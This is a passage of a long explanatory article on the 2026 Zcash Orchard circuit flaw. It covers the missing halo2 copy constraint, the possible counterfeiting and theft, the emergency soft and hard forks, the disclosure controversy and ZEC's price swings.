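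An Orchard wallet derives several keys from one master secret, as BlockSec explains. The signing key authorises payments, and the nullifier key is one input to each coin's nullifier. The wallet combines these two keys with a random value to compute the incoming viewing key, which lets its holder recognise and read incoming payments but should not let them spend anything.

An Orchard address is a pair of points. The wallet chooses the first and multiplies it by the viewing key to get the second. It can repeat this with any number of first points, so a user can give each payer a different address while keeping the same keys.

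When someone spends a note, the circuit repeats the multiplication with the payer's viewing key and compares the result with the second point in the note's address. If they match, the payer has used the note's viewing key, and the signing and nullifier keys must also be correct because the viewing key was computed from them. This condition is called "diversified-address integrity" on GitHub. The rule that each note has one owner and one nullifier depends on it.

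### The missing constraint

Adding a point to itself one step at a time would take far too long, so the circuit uses a method called double-and-add. Multiplying a point by 13, for example, takes three doublings and two additions of the original point, instead of twelve additions. The keys in Orchard have about 255 binary digits, so the calculation takes about that many rounds, which the circuit sets out in the rows of its grid.

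Every round uses the starting point, so every row has its own copy of it. One constraint required the copies to equal each other, but the programmers had left out another that should have required them to equal the point in the coin's address. It was as if an accountant had checked that every line of an invoice used the same unit price but never compared it with the price list.

The omission occurred because the code used the wrong one of two similar functions in the halo2 library. The function it used only writes a number into a cell. The code needed the function that also adds a copy constraint, which requires the cell to hold the same value as an existing cell.

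The error was in the long middle stage of the calculation, where the code saves time by using addition formulas that fail in a few special cases. According to GitHub, this shortcut is safe in principle, because an attacker would have to work back from a point to the secret number to reach one of those cases. But the shortcut required the middle stage to have its own copies of the starting point, and nothing connected those copies to the original.

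According to the disclosure by Wilcox and colleagues, a dishonest payer could therefore supply false inputs to the multiplication and still pass the check. The rest of the circuit could work as designed and still accept keys unrelated to the coin.

### Spending one coin many times

A forger who bypassed the ownership check could use a nullifier key other than the coin's own. A different key gives a different nullifier, which the nodes accept as new.

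The forger would have needed only one real coin, since each false payment goes to a new note that can also be spent. Repeated doubling, as in Hornby's test, would turn 1 ZEC into almost 16.8 million after 24 rounds, slightly more than all the ZEC in existence in April 2026.

A forger could have created unlimited coins inside Orchard, but the turnstile capped how many could leave. Wilcox and colleagues' description of the potential counterfeiting as unlimited is therefore compatible with GitHub's statement that unbounded inflation of the total supply was not possible.

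This kind of attack leaves no trace on the ledger, because an honest nullifier looks like a random number and the proof hides the key used to compute it. The nodes could not identify the false nullifiers at the time, and investigators still cannot.

The flaw broke only soundness, so it never put users' privacy at risk. According to ZODL's statement on the repair, *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, the flaw also did not affect payments in Sapling or at transparent addresses.

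### Spending someone else's coin

The ownership check also made sure the payer signed with the right key. Without it, an attacker could have used their own key to authorise spending another person's note.

Unlike double-spending, this theft required the attacker to know the private contents of the victim's note. According to GitHub, the attacker might have learned them from the victim's incoming viewing key. A random attacker therefore could not have stolen most people's coins, although some careful users were among the exceptions.

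GitHub's example is a hardware wallet, a small device that keeps the spending keys off ordinary computers. The owner usually pairs it with a software wallet on a computer or phone, which holds the viewing key and displays the balance. The hardware wallet was supposed to keep the money safe even if an attacker broke into the software wallet, but the flaw would have let the attacker spend it. Similarly, an owner might give an accountant a viewing key on the understanding that it could not be used to spend the money.

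Theft moves real coins without creating new ones, so the turnstile can't detect it. According to GitHub, this might have made theft the more attractive option for an attacker. But unlike double-spending, theft has a victim who could notice that the coin can no longer be spent, or that its nullifier is on the ledger even though they never published it. Even then, the victim could not easily tell whether the thief had used the flaw or stolen the spending key.

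The ZODL statement and the main text of the 4 June disclosure discuss double-spending or counterfeiting but not theft. Neither possibility requires another bug. A user who lost Orchard coins before June 2026 and blamed a stolen key might have been wrong about the cause.

### Why ordinary tests passed

Ordinary tests and four years of real payments used honest wallet software, which always copies the correct starting point into every row. Its proofs are therefore valid with or without the missing constraint.

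The security firm zkSecurity (2026), which audited the corrected circuit in June, calls this kind of gap "invisible on the happy path", meaning that it doesn't show when everyone follows the rules. It traces the problem to a confusion that halo2 makes easy. When a programmer passes a value to a gadget, the gadget uses it only to fill in the grid. Enforcing the value takes a separate constraint, but programmers may assume that passing it in is enough.

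zkSecurity found the same trap in a related gadget, which multiplies points that are fixed in advance. A programmer who gives it the same secret number for two multiplications might expect the circuit to enforce that both use that number, but it does not. Orchard doesn't rely on this, so its users were not at risk. Still, a second case in the same library suggests that the Orchard error was more than one programmer's lapse.

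To catch the flaw, a test would have had to try to get false values accepted. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a testing tool that replaces correct values with false ones and reports a flaw if the system accepts them. The researchers tried it on four toolchains, the software that programmers use to build circuits, and found 13 bugs. Seven could break soundness, and six of those were found because the toolchain accepted a false value. One was in gnark, a library unrelated to halo2, and involved unconstrained values in the multiplication of curve points, the same operation that went wrong in Orchard.

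This doesn't show that the tool would have found Orchard's flaw, because a tester also has to choose which values to falsify and how. If the tester had picked a false starting point at random, the final answer would normally have been wrong, and the circuit would have rejected it. To find the flaw, the tester would have had to suspect that particular cell or use a tool that tests individual constraints.

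### How common such flaws are

Under-constrained circuits were already the best-known problem in the field when Hornby began his search. Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 flaws up to 2024. Of these, 99 were in circuits, and 95 of those involved too few constraints. In 14 of the 95, the programmer had assigned a value without constraining it, which is the closest match to Orchard's flaw. The survey also describes a "boomerang" error, in which a program takes a properly constrained value out of the circuit and puts it back without renewing the constraint. This also fits Orchard well, but the survey includes only one case in the wider category that this error belongs to.

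These figures cover only published flaws, so they don't show what share of circuits are faulty. They may also understate other kinds of error. *zkFuzz* (2025) argues that earlier definitions missed circuits with too many constraints, which reject honest proofs, and some under-constrained circuits whose software crashes on certain inputs. These two kinds made up nearly half of the real bugs in its evaluation. Having too few constraints is still the more dangerous error for a currency, because users will soon complain if a circuit rejects honest payments.

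Other teams had made similar mistakes with halo2. Trail of Bits' *A deep dive into Axiom’s Halo2 circuits* (2025) describes two audits in which the firm found several soundness and under-constrained bugs in a system for making proofs about Ethereum's history. It attributes part of the risk to halo2's low-level interface, which leaves programmers to add many of the constraints by hand.

Existing automated tools for finding these bugs would probably have been little help with Orchard. Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026) cite the Orchard flaw as one reason for their study, *ZKP Security Tools and Verification*. They ran six tools on 70 real flaws in circuits written in Circom, the language that most such tools support. They tested each flaw first in a small isolated piece of code and then, for the 56 that still compiled, in the complete project. The table shows how many flaws at least one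 tool caught.

| Cause of the flaw | Isolated code | Complete project |
|---|---|---|
| Value assigned but not constrained | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Missing constraint on an input | 10 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Logic wrongly translated into constraints | 9 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| Faulty circuit design | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| All causes, including others | 32 of 70 | 11 of 56 |

The tools caught all six flaws of the Orchard type when the researchers pointed them at the right few lines, though that is a small sample. On complete projects, they often ran out of time or crashed. This makes Hornby's decision to aim his search at one circuit look sensible, although he used a language model rather than one of these tools. Few of the tools that Kolozyan and colleagues list can read halo2 circuits.

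The researchers also surveyed 48 people who build or audit such systems. Of those who answered, 72% considered under-constrained circuits hard to detect by hand, and 70% thought existing tools covered them adequately. The test results suggest that the 70% were too optimistic, at least about large projects. Respondents considered language models weak at finding flaws in circuits, although Opus 4.8 had pointed out such a flaw to Hornby in May.

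Known attacks are much rarer than known flaws. Chaliasos and colleagues had found no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a system of this kind by 2024, but they warned that attacks on private systems are especially hard to detect. The lack of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that no one has attacked a currency like Zcash, where a successful forger has no reason to come forward.

### The correction and the dates of the exposure

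The correction was small. ZODL's engineers added a copy constraint to the first row of the calculation, which requires its starting point to equal the one in the coin's address. The existing constraint between rows then forces the later copies to match. Since the hard fork of 3 June, nodes have used the corrected circuit's verification key for new payments, but they still use the old key for earlier ones, so any forged payment from before the repair still counts as valid. GitHub also advised other projects that use the library to upgrade and to check their own code for the same mistake.

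Orchard opened at 11:50 a.m. Mountain time on 31 May 2022, and Hornby found the flaw on the evening of 29 May 2026, two days before Orchard's fourth anniversary. BlockSec's statement that the flaw "went undetected for over four years" is therefore slightly wrong. The network remained exposed until it disabled Orchard payments at about 9:30 p.m. Mountain time on 1 June. *Pricing the Unprovable* (2026), a paper on how markets value coins whose supply nobody can verify, puts this at 03:30 UTC on 2 June, based on the block's timestamp. An attacker could have used the flaw for four years, one day and about ten hours.

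The faulty code is older than the pool, but nobody has published when the error was introduced. ZODL lists every version of the gadget library before the fix as affected, which suggests the error was there from the first release. GitHub's entry lists the version that introduced it as unknown. If the error does go back that far, the code QEDIT audited in 2021 may have contained it.

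## The emergency repair, 30 May to 3 June 2026

The repair took just under four days, from Hornby's report to the return of Orchard payments. The network stopped accepting Orchard payments after about 70 hours, so the flaw could no longer be exploited, and switched to the corrected circuit a day later. Most of the times below come from ZODL's account, *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, and from GitHub's advisory. They use Eastern and Mountain time, which were four and six hours behind UTC that week.

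| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 May, 05:53 | Hornby reports the flaw to ZODL's engineers |
| 30 May, 12:30 | ZODL acknowledges the report |
| 30 May, 14:00 | The engineers call Josh Swihart, ZODL's founder and chief executive |
| Late 31 May or early 1 June | ZODL starts contacting miners and exchanges in private |
| 1 June, about 23:30 | Miners and exchanges receive the patched software |
| 2 June, 02:00 | Planned time of the soft fork; the attempt fails |
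| 2 June, about 03:30 | A second attempt disables Orchard payments at block 3,363,426 |
| 2 June, 06:00 to 07:00 | The network settles on the new rules |
| 2 June, 18:00 | Planned return of Orchard payments, which ZODL postpones |
| 3 June, 04:05 | The hard fork, NU6.2, restores Orchard payments at block 3,364,600 |

Three ZODL engineers, Daira-Emma Hopwood, Kris Nuttycombe and Jack Grigg, confirmed the flaw within hours. Swihart wrote on X on 7 June that they already had a fix by the time he joined their call on Saturday morning, according to HODLFM's *Zcash fixes critical Orchard bug*. They still had to get it adopted, because the rules change in practice only when miners, who compete to add new blocks, run the new software. Most miners work through pools that combine their computing power, so ZODL most needed the pools to install it.

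### Why there were two steps

The first patch made nodes reject every transaction that touched Orchard. This blocked any use of the flaw and revealed only that something was wrong with the pool. ZODL did not release the corrected circuit straight away because Zcash's code is public, and anyone who compared the new version with the old one would have seen which constraint was missing while the network was still open to attack.

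Even this was a useful hint, since Hornby had found the flaw within about a day of pointing a new model at the right code. But miners and exchanges had the patch for only about four hours before it took effect, so any attacker among them had little time.

The second step, the hard fork, introduced the corrected circuit and its new verification key. In the release notes for version 6.12.5 of the zcashd node software, Zcash's developers promised to publish the source code for this step immediately after the soft fork, when revealing the flaw would be much less dangerous because nobody could use it on Zcash anymore.

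### The failed first attempt

Miners and exchanges originally had two and a half hours to install the first patch. Swihart later conceded this was too optimistic. Mining pools and exchanges wanted to read the code and compile it themselves to be sure it did nothing else. ZODL blames the failure on "coordination challenges" and doesn't name the miners who were late.

Swihart credited the mining pools ViaBTC and Foundry with key roles in the response, according to The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade* (2026). Foundry had formally opened its Zcash pool only seven weeks earlier (Roberts, *Bitcoin mining giant Foundry adds new pool for privacy-focused Zcash*, 2026).

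Version 6.12.5 of zcashd had set the soft fork for block 3,363,366. ZODL's engineers quickly wrote a second patch that delayed it by 60 blocks, or about 75 minutes. For the other node program, the Zcash Foundation's Zebra, version 4.5.2 was apparently for the first attempt, and version 4.5.3 was for the second. Both Zebra versions also made nodes discard any Orchard payments still waiting to enter a block.

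Sources give different times for when the second attempt took effect. Live Bitcoin News' *Zcash emergency upgrade fixes critical bug as ZEC eyes 610 breakout*, relaying a post by the Zcash Foundation, gives about 02:00 UTC. ZODL's first public notice, *Coordinated Zcash Network Upgrade Underway* (2026), gives 02:30, but ZODL's later account implies about 04:00. GitHub's timeline gives 03:30.

The block's own timestamp supports GitHub. The Foundation's 02:00 was probably the time planned for the first attempt.

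### A split that lasted into the morning

The second attempt also ran into trouble because some miners had still not upgraded. They kept adding Orchard payments to their blocks, upgraded nodes rejected those blocks, and the ledger split into competing branches. In a reply to ZODL's notice, the operator of Cipherscan, a website that displays the ledger, counted 37 abandoned blocks and reported that the longest losing branch began five blocks after the soft fork and ran for 25 blocks.

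Such a split can end without everyone upgrading, because old nodes also accept the new blocks and follow the valid branch with the most computing work behind it. Once the upgraded miners' branch had more work behind it, the remaining nodes switched to it and dropped the 25 blocks. Any Orchard payment in those blocks disappeared from the ledger, including any attempt to exploit the flaw. Ordinary payments in a dropped block also lose their confirmation until another miner includes them, so for part of that night, someone who had accepted a payment could have seen it undone.

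Swihart's team could not confirm that the new rules had won until after 06:00 UTC, and ZODL considers the network stable from about 07:00.

ZODL then planned to restore Orchard at 18:00 the same day. Several mining pools asked for more time to install and test the software across time zones, according to Bankless' *Zcash Pauses Orchard Pool for Emergency Fix as ZEC Surges Past $600*, and ZODL postponed the hard fork by ten hours. Swihart described the hard fork as smoother than the soft fork. Zcash Foundation's *Zebra 5.0.0 (NU6.2)* (2026) added the corrected circuit and a rule that rejects Orchard proofs of an irregular size.

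### Three dates for one repair

The soft fork took place late in the evening of 1 June in North America, when it was already 2 June in UTC. The hard fork took place at 12:05 a.m. on 3 June in New York, when it was still 2 June in Mountain time. This explains why Wilcox and colleagues write in the same post that the fix was deployed on 1 June and the emergency response was completed on 2 June. Those dates fit the soft fork and the hard fork, respectively, in Mountain time. The Defiant relays the Zcash Foundation's dates as 2 June for the soft fork and 3 June for the hard fork, which are correct in UTC.

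Other security releases from the same days add to the confusion. The Zcash Foundation had published *Zebra 4.5.0 Release* by 29 May, before Hornby reported the Orchard flaw. Its critical fix was for a bug in transparent payments that could make Zebra miscount the signature checks in a block and misapply the limit of 20,000. *Zcash Outage Claim Disputed After Explorer Sync Issues* (Le, 2026) treats an emergency Zebra patch in early June, which was needed to prevent a network split, as separate from the Orchard repair.

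### Did the network stop for four hours?

On 3 June, social media accounts reported that Zcash had produced no blocks for more than four hours. Several block explorers had stopped at block 3,364,601, the second block under the new rules, timestamped 05:27 UTC. Mert Mumtaz, chief executive of the blockchain infrastructure company Helius, replied that the network was running and that the explorers had probably not updated their nodes.

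Mumtaz was right. On another explorer, zec.rocks, *Details for the Zcash block #3363814* (2026) gives a time of 11:38:42 on 2 June, and *Details for the Zcash block #3365128* (2026) gives 15:08:24 on 3 June. Miners added 1,314 blocks between those times, an average of one every 75.3 seconds. The target is 75 seconds, so the network fell only about seven minutes behind schedule in more than 27 hours. A four-hour halt would have left it about 190 blocks behind.

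The stuck explorers were probably showing an abandoned branch. At the network's normal pace, miners would have reached block 3,364,601 at about 04:07, not 05:27. If the 05:27 timestamp is right, the few miners still using the old rules took well over an hour to produce two blocks.

That also makes it unlikely that Foundry, which has about 30% of Zcash's mining power, was still mining the old branch, as one member of the Zcash forum suspected after noticing that the company's explorer was out of date. With that much power, Foundry would have mined two blocks in less than ten minutes on average. The network also adjusts the difficulty of mining to the power available, and the difficulty was about 7% higher eleven hours after the hard fork than it had been the day before, so there is no sign that a large share of miners had stayed on the old branch.

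### What users lost

Nobody could send or receive Orchard coins for about 24.5 hours, and about 4.5 million ZEC was stuck in the pool. Some of the owners had not chosen to put their money there. One forum member discovered that Cake Wallet, a popular independent wallet, had automatically moved coins into a shielded pool.

For many users, problems continued after the freeze ended. Wallets had to use the new circuit to make Orchard payments, and the hard fork also changed an identifier that wallets include in every payment, so outdated wallets could have trouble sending transparent coins too. ZODL's wallet was the first to work again, but at least one Cake Wallet user could not switch to it because it didn't accept their type of recovery phrase. Unless they had a suitable backup, node operators who had followed the wrong branch had to download and check the whole ledger again, which users reported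 could take a day.

It is less clear what happened at the exchanges. Le relays a claim that deposits at Binance and Kraken were effectively frozen, but the claim rested on the mistaken belief that the network had stopped. Still, an exchange with an outdated node could not have credited deposits, so some probably did pause them. ZODL maintains that, throughout the repair, customers could trade ZEC already held on exchanges. Marty Bent, a bitcoin advocate, argues in TFTC's *Zcash Orchard Vulnerability* (2026) that people "literally could not sell". That may be true of people whose coins were in Orchard or in a broken wallet, but the price kept moving on 3 June, so others must have been trading.

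### The argument over secrecy

ZODL had arranged the freeze privately with miners and exchanges, and ordinary users learned of it only after it took effect. One forum member replied that the news "seriously damages the 'Unstoppable Money' thesis". Bent wrote that three developers and three mining pools had frozen billions of dollars without any public discussion. Torpey reports in *Zcash Bug Could Have Let Attackers Print Cryptocurrency Out of Thin Air* that the bitcoin researcher Peter Todd, who held ZEC himself, also regarded a forced freeze as a serious blow to holders.

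ZODL says in its defence that it could not have changed the rules alone, and that miners, exchanges and node operators "independently chose to support the remediation". The failed first attempt supports this, because the pools insisted on reading the code and missed ZODL's deadline, and ZODL had to wait for them. The pools later got more time for the hard fork as well.

Miners could refuse the soft fork, but holders of Orchard coins, whose money was at stake, had no say. A soft fork needs only a majority of mining power, and old nodes then follow the winning branch whether or not their operators approve. Node operators did have to choose whether to install the hard fork, but refusing meant staying on a branch that almost nobody was mining. Bent's count of three pools may not be exact, but there were few enough important pools for ZODL to contact them all in about a day.

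Bent also asks what would happen if a government demanded a freeze. Technically, the same pools could impose one. They would have less reason to than in June, when they were protecting the value of the coin they mine. But a government could threaten them with legal penalties, and Foundry is based in New York State.

I think the case for secrecy before the soft fork is strong. A public debate would have alerted attackers to a flaw that let them create coins undetected, and no one has proposed a way to consult every holder without alerting attackers too. ZODL also went public much faster than Zcash's developers had in 2018, when they kept a counterfeiting flaw secret for eleven months.

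The case is weaker for the day between the two forks. The chief operating officer of Cake Wallet, who goes by Seth for Privacy, complained that his team learned of the problem from a public post on X, that ZODL ignored the team's questions for days, and that useful information arrived only hours before the hard fork. He called this an "abuse of the insider access that ZODL has". "Days" may be an exaggeration, since by Swihart's account the first announcement came less than a day before the hard fork. Swihart replied that he had no time to explain responsible disclosure, which Seth didn't seem to understand.

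That reply doesn't address the complaint. Once the soft fork had won, nobody could exploit the flaw on Zcash, and wallet developers could have prepared for a new network identifier and a new release without knowing where the flaw was. ZODL's one remaining reason for caution was that it was still warning other projects that had copied Orchard's technology. That could justify holding back the corrected circuit for a few more hours, but not leaving a major wallet's questions unanswered.

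## The disclosure and the fall in price

ZEC rose while the network was repairing Orchard and crashed after the repair. On 3 June the price climbed while the wider crypto market was falling, according to CoinGape's *Zcash Foundation Releases Upgrade to Fix Orchard Bug as ZEC Rallies*. On 5 June, less than a day after investors learned from the counterfeiting disclosure how serious the flaw had been, the price dropped to about $303.

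### Two descriptions of one flaw

The Zcash Foundation and ZODL, which had carried out the repair, described the flaw first. Digital Money Box's *Zcash Fixes Critical Orchard Vulnerability As ZEC Holds $600 Support* quotes the Foundation as saying that an attacker might have spent coins twice within Orchard but had "no ability to inflate the total ZEC supply". In a 3 June post on X, which Live Bitcoin News reproduced, the Foundation wrote, "Total ZEC supply confirmed intact throughout."

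ZODL was less consistent. Near the top of *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, it wrote that "no impact to the total ZEC supply has been detected", which only described what its engineers had found. By the end, it said without qualification that the supply "remained intact".

The next day, Shielded Labs published its own account, written by Wilcox and colleagues. A copy of the post is timestamped 9:33 p.m., almost certainly in UTC, which was 5:33 p.m. in New York. The table compares their account with ZODL's.

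| | ZODL, after the repair | Shielded Labs, 4 June |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker could do | Spend coins twice within Orchard | Create unlimited counterfeit coins within Orchard |
| Total supply | Safe, thanks to the turnstile | Needs an upgrade before anyone can verify it |
| Earlier use of the flaw | No evidence of any | Unlikely, but cryptography cannot settle it |
| How long the flaw existed | Implied by a list of affected software versions | May 2022 to June 2026 |
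| Working exploit | Not mentioned | Hornby wrote one and tested it privately |

The two accounts describe the same flaw, and both can be right about the supply if ZODL meant the public pool balances and Shielded Labs meant the coins people believed they owned.

The row about earlier use probably mattered most to investors. Those who read on 3 June that there was "no evidence" of misuse could reasonably have assumed that ZODL had run a check that would have exposed it. ZODL's statement describes comparing the balances of the pools, which can reveal forgery only after more coins have left a pool than entered it. Wilcox and colleagues explained that nobody could run a conclusive check. They also told users not to rely on "our assessment, or anyone else's", which was honest but gave nervous investors little reason to keep their tokens.

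The second account doesn't seem to have come from a feud between the organisations. Wilcox and colleagues thanked Kris Nuttycombe, one of the three ZODL engineers who had confirmed the flaw, for reviewing their post. The other reviewers included Sean Bowe, who devised Halo, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. According to The Defiant, Shielded Labs and the Foundation agreed that nobody was known to have exploited the flaw and that it hadn't affected users' privacy.

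### How far the price fell

Press reports put the fall at 31%, more than 40%, about 50% and more than 50%. The figures differ because the reports measure the same crash from different starting prices and to different end times.

The lowest and earliest figure comes from The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%* (2026), which gives a price of $409.64 at 11 p.m. in New York on 4 June, about five and a half hours after the post. A 31% fall over 24 hours means the price had been about $594 at the same time the night before (409.64 ÷ 0.69).

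The price kept falling overnight. Young, in *Zcash nosedives after counterfeit vulnerability revealed*, reported that it fell more than 40% in 24 hours, to just above $300, and that Zcash lost $3.8 billion in market value (the price multiplied by the number of coins). With about 16.7 million coins in existence, that loss is roughly $228 per coin, so the price 24 hours earlier must have been around $530. Young gives a price of $600 for earlier in the week, so it had already fallen well before the 24-hour period began.

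The highest figure covers the whole drop, which The Block reported on 8 June as a fall from around $630 to a low of roughly $303, or 52%. The Star's *Crypto token’s wipeout shows scale of AI-hacking threat*, a reprinted Bloomberg article, rounds the fall to about 50% without giving prices.

| Report | Starting price | Final price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Block, 4 June | $594 (calculated) | $409.64 | 31% |
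| Young | $530 (calculated) | just above $300 | about 43% |
| The Block, 8 June | about $630 | about $303 | 52% |

ZEC lost about half its value in all, and a good part of that loss came after the night of 4 June. Between The Block's reading that night and the low on 5 June, the price fell by 26%.

Borrowed money made the crash worse. Many traders borrow to make larger bets on a coin. When a trader's collateral no longer covers the losses, the exchange automatically closes the bet, which is called a liquidation. Liquidating a bet on a rising price means selling the coin, which pushes the price down further and can trigger more liquidations. Young cites $120 million of ZEC liquidations in 24 hours, more than 61% of them bets that the price would rise.

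That comes to about $73 million of forced selling. The other $47 million or so belonged to traders who had bet on a fall, which is odd on a day when the price halved. The exchanges would have closed those bets when the price rose, so the price probably rebounded sharply several times on the way down.

Forced selling can't have started the crash, though, and $73 million is small beside a $3.8 billion loss of market value. The comparison slightly understates the effect of forced selling, because a few sales at a low price reduce the value of every coin, including those nobody is selling.

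### What investors feared

The best-known seller was Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX and chief investment officer of Maelstrom. After the disclosure, he announced that he had sold all his ZEC. Young quotes his reason: "The privacy from AI, govt, big tech narrative demands perfection not improbability."

Shielded Labs had called misuse improbable. Hayes did not allege that anyone had forged coins, but he thought "improbable" wasn't good enough for a currency that people buy to protect themselves from governments and large companies. ZODL pointed out that Bitcoin, Ethereum and Monero had all dealt with serious flaws too. But Hayes's standard makes more sense for Zcash than for bitcoin, because bitcoin's owners can count the coins after a mistake.

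Some users of the Zcash forum were more worried about counterfeit coins that might already exist. One asked who would compensate the victims if there were any, and whether innocent holders would lose their money. Another replied, "I believe there is no counterfeit ZEC", and argued that the real problem was the chance that AI would find more flaws like this one. That user thought rich people would not keep their savings in such a system without a guarantee that it had no bugs.

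The size of the fall suggests that the second user's view was closer to that of traders. The turnstile limited what a forger could take to the ZEC held in Orchard, worth about $2.8 billion at the late-May price, and ZEC at transparent addresses would still have been valid.

As the price fell from $630 to $303, ZEC's total market value dropped by about $5.5 billion. That is nearly twice what Orchard's holders could have lost if a forger had emptied the pool, and Shielded Labs thought it unlikely that anyone had forged coins. If investors had worried only about existing counterfeits, the price should have fallen much less. Most of the loss therefore probably came from fear of further flaws, doubts about future demand for the coin, and the forced selling.

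### The rest of the market

The first week of June was bad for cryptocurrencies generally. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Arthur Hayes' Zcash (ZEC) Exit, Bitcoin Treasury Collapse, and CLARITY Act Battle*, lists two troubles besides Zcash: mounting losses at companies that had bought large amounts of bitcoin, and a renewed fight over the CLARITY Act, a US bill to regulate crypto markets. Young adds that investors were still recovering from the April thefts of $290 million from KelpDAO and $270 million from Drift.

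Some of ZEC's fall might have happened anyway, since the price seems to have started slipping before Shielded Labs published its post. The Block wrote that "much of" the 31% decline came in the five hours after the post, which implies that some of it came earlier. The calculated prices suggest the same if Young's 24 hours began before the post, as seems likely. If so, the price had already fallen from about $594 to about $530, and the remaining $227 or so, nearly four fifths of the fall, came after the disclosure. These numbers are rough, but the disclosure still appears to account for most of the fall.

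Other coins fell too, though the available comparison, with the trading platform Hyperliquid's coin HYPE, is imperfect. HYPE set a record at the start of June, dropped to around $53 and then passed its old record within two weeks, reaching $76.70. The old record was below $76.70, so the fall was at most 31%, and HYPE had no counterfeiting flaw to explain the drop. ZEC lost more than that in a single day, after rising on 3 June while the market fell.

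Comparisons of this kind may understate the effect of the news, because the Zcash flaw probably hurt other coins too. Simon Shockey, a strategist at the wallet company Privy, told Young's outlet, Sherwood News, that coins other than bitcoin had become "very oversold" after the flaw shook confidence. If Shockey is right, the disclosure also caused part of the wider fall, and subtracting all of that fall from ZEC's loss would be a mistake.

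### The recovery

On Saturday 6 June, ZODL and four other organisations proposed replacing Orchard with Ironwood. By early Monday, ZEC was at $428.67. The Block's headline called this a 42% rebound, which is correct but makes the recovery look larger than it was, because a coin that has lost 52% must gain 108% to return to its earlier price. ZEC had recovered about 38% of the fall in its dollar price.

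Ironwood may have helped the price recover, although prices often bounce after a wave of forced selling. About a week later, ZEC gained more than 22% in one day. Sherwood News reported that on the Friday before, Wilcox had announced that Anthropic had checked Zcash with its Mythos model and found no other serious bugs. But the whole crypto market also rose by about $83 billion on the day of ZEC's gain, on hopes for an end to the Iranian conflict and for the CLARITY Act.

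The table shows the price from there to December. The last column compares each price with $630, The Block's pre-disclosure figure.

| Date in 2026 | Price of ZEC | Compared with $630 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | about $303 (low) | −52% |
| 8 June | $428.67 | −32% |
| 24 August | $841 | +33% |
| 5 September | above $1,000 | at least +59% |
| 23 September | briefly above $1,600 | at least +154% |
| 26 November | $675.16 | +7% |
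| 4 December | $919.28 | +46% |

ZEC recovered its losses in August, about eleven weeks after the disclosure. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Zcash soars to eight-year high amid crypto rally*, reported a 66% rise in one week to $841, which implies a price of about $507 the week before. The Ironwood pool had then been open for almost three weeks, so replacing the faulty pool had not been enough to bring the price back to $630.

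Grigera Naón attributes the jump to a rally across the crypto market and to the investment manager Grayscale, which filed an amended application on 21 August to turn its Zcash Trust into an exchange-traded fund (ETF). People can buy shares in an ETF on the stock market without handling any coins. They don't need to use Orchard or Ironwood themselves, so their interest is weak evidence of confidence in the cryptography.

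By early September the fund had opened, with $414.7 million in assets, and ZEC had passed $1,000, according to Whale Alert's *Zcash Surges Above $1,000 as Short Liquidations Mount* (2026). This time the exchanges closed about $34.5 million of bets that the price would fall, and the forced buying drove the price higher. Hayes, who had demanded perfection in June, was publicly backing Zcash again.

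The price peaked on 23 September. *Zcash hits record high of $1,600 as token’s privacy narrative strikes chord* (Grigera Naón, 2026) calls the peak a record in the headline and a ten-year high in the text. The article attributes the rise to growing interest in financial privacy, fear of AI surveillance, purchases by large investors and a new Zcash product on the Paris and Amsterdam stock exchanges, among other things. Bitcoin had also briefly risen above $87,000. The article does not mention the Orchard flaw, which had halved the price less than four months earlier, or its repair.

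ZEC then lost more than half its value again over two months, without a comparable disclosure. On 7 November it fell 5.6%, the largest drop that day among the 50 biggest coins, while bitcoin and Ethereum's coin barely moved. Daodu (2026), in *Zcash Dropped 6% in a Day, the Most in the Top 50*, found no hack or removal from an exchange to explain the drop, and suggested that the causes were a single ETF and a crowded trade, in which many investors have made the same bet and may all try to get out at once. By 26 November the price was $675.16, according to EconoTimes' *Zcash’s 24-Hour Loss Passes 12% After Brief Dip Below 670 USDT* (2026). That is 58% below the September peak, a larger percentage fall than in June. The June crash therefore stands out mainly for its speed and for how closely it followed the disclosure.

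In early December, ZEC rose because of fears about other currencies' cryptography. On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft publicly backed a warning from the US National Security Agency about the risk quantum computers pose to encryption. *As Bitcoin stumbles, Zcash surges 27% as it accelerates a quantum-resistant upgrade* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other leading coins had their worst fall in two years that day, and attributes ZEC's rise to investors who thought Zcash was ahead in preparing for quantum computers.

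The size of this rise also depends on when it is measured. EconoTimes' *Zcash Rises 33.18% as Bitcoin Falls; Bonsai Proposal Presented* (2026) gives a price of $919.28 at 12:12 UTC on 4 December, up 33% in 24 hours. About six hours later, Grigera Naón reported a price close to $900 and a 24-hour gain of 13%, although the headline gives 27%. The price had hardly changed between the two reports. The later gain was smaller mostly because ZEC had risen from about $690 to about $800 during the same six hours the day before, so the gain was measured from a higher starting price.

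Bitcoin stood at $51,056 that morning, 41% below its September high, and ZEC was 43% below its own. Investors were buying ZEC partly for technology that was not yet finished. On 3 December, a Zcash development team called Zakura had presented Bonsai, a new signature system for transparent addresses, which it hoped to deliver within weeks.

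## The search for counterfeit coins and the Ironwood upgrade

Nobody has found evidence that anyone exploited the Orchard flaw before Hornby found it, but the possibility can't be ruled out. The Ironwood upgrade, which replaced Orchard on 28 July 2026, stops any coins forged in Orchard from adding to the amount of ZEC that people can spend, but it didn't settle whether anyone had forged coins. If someone did, the owners who leave Orchard last will bear the loss.

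### How the supply could be intact and the counterfeits unlimited

In early June, ZODL and the Zcash Foundation told holders that the supply was intact. A day later, Shielded Labs said an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeits. These statements could both be true. Suppose, for example, that people put 100 coins into a pool and a forger inside it makes 30 counterfeit ones.

| What happens | Pool's public balance | Coins in wallets inside the pool | Coins that have left |
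|---|---|---|---|
| Owners deposit 100 real coins | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| A forger makes 30 false coins | 100 | 130 | 0 |
| The forger withdraws 30 | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| Other owners withdraw 70 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| The last owners try to withdraw 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |

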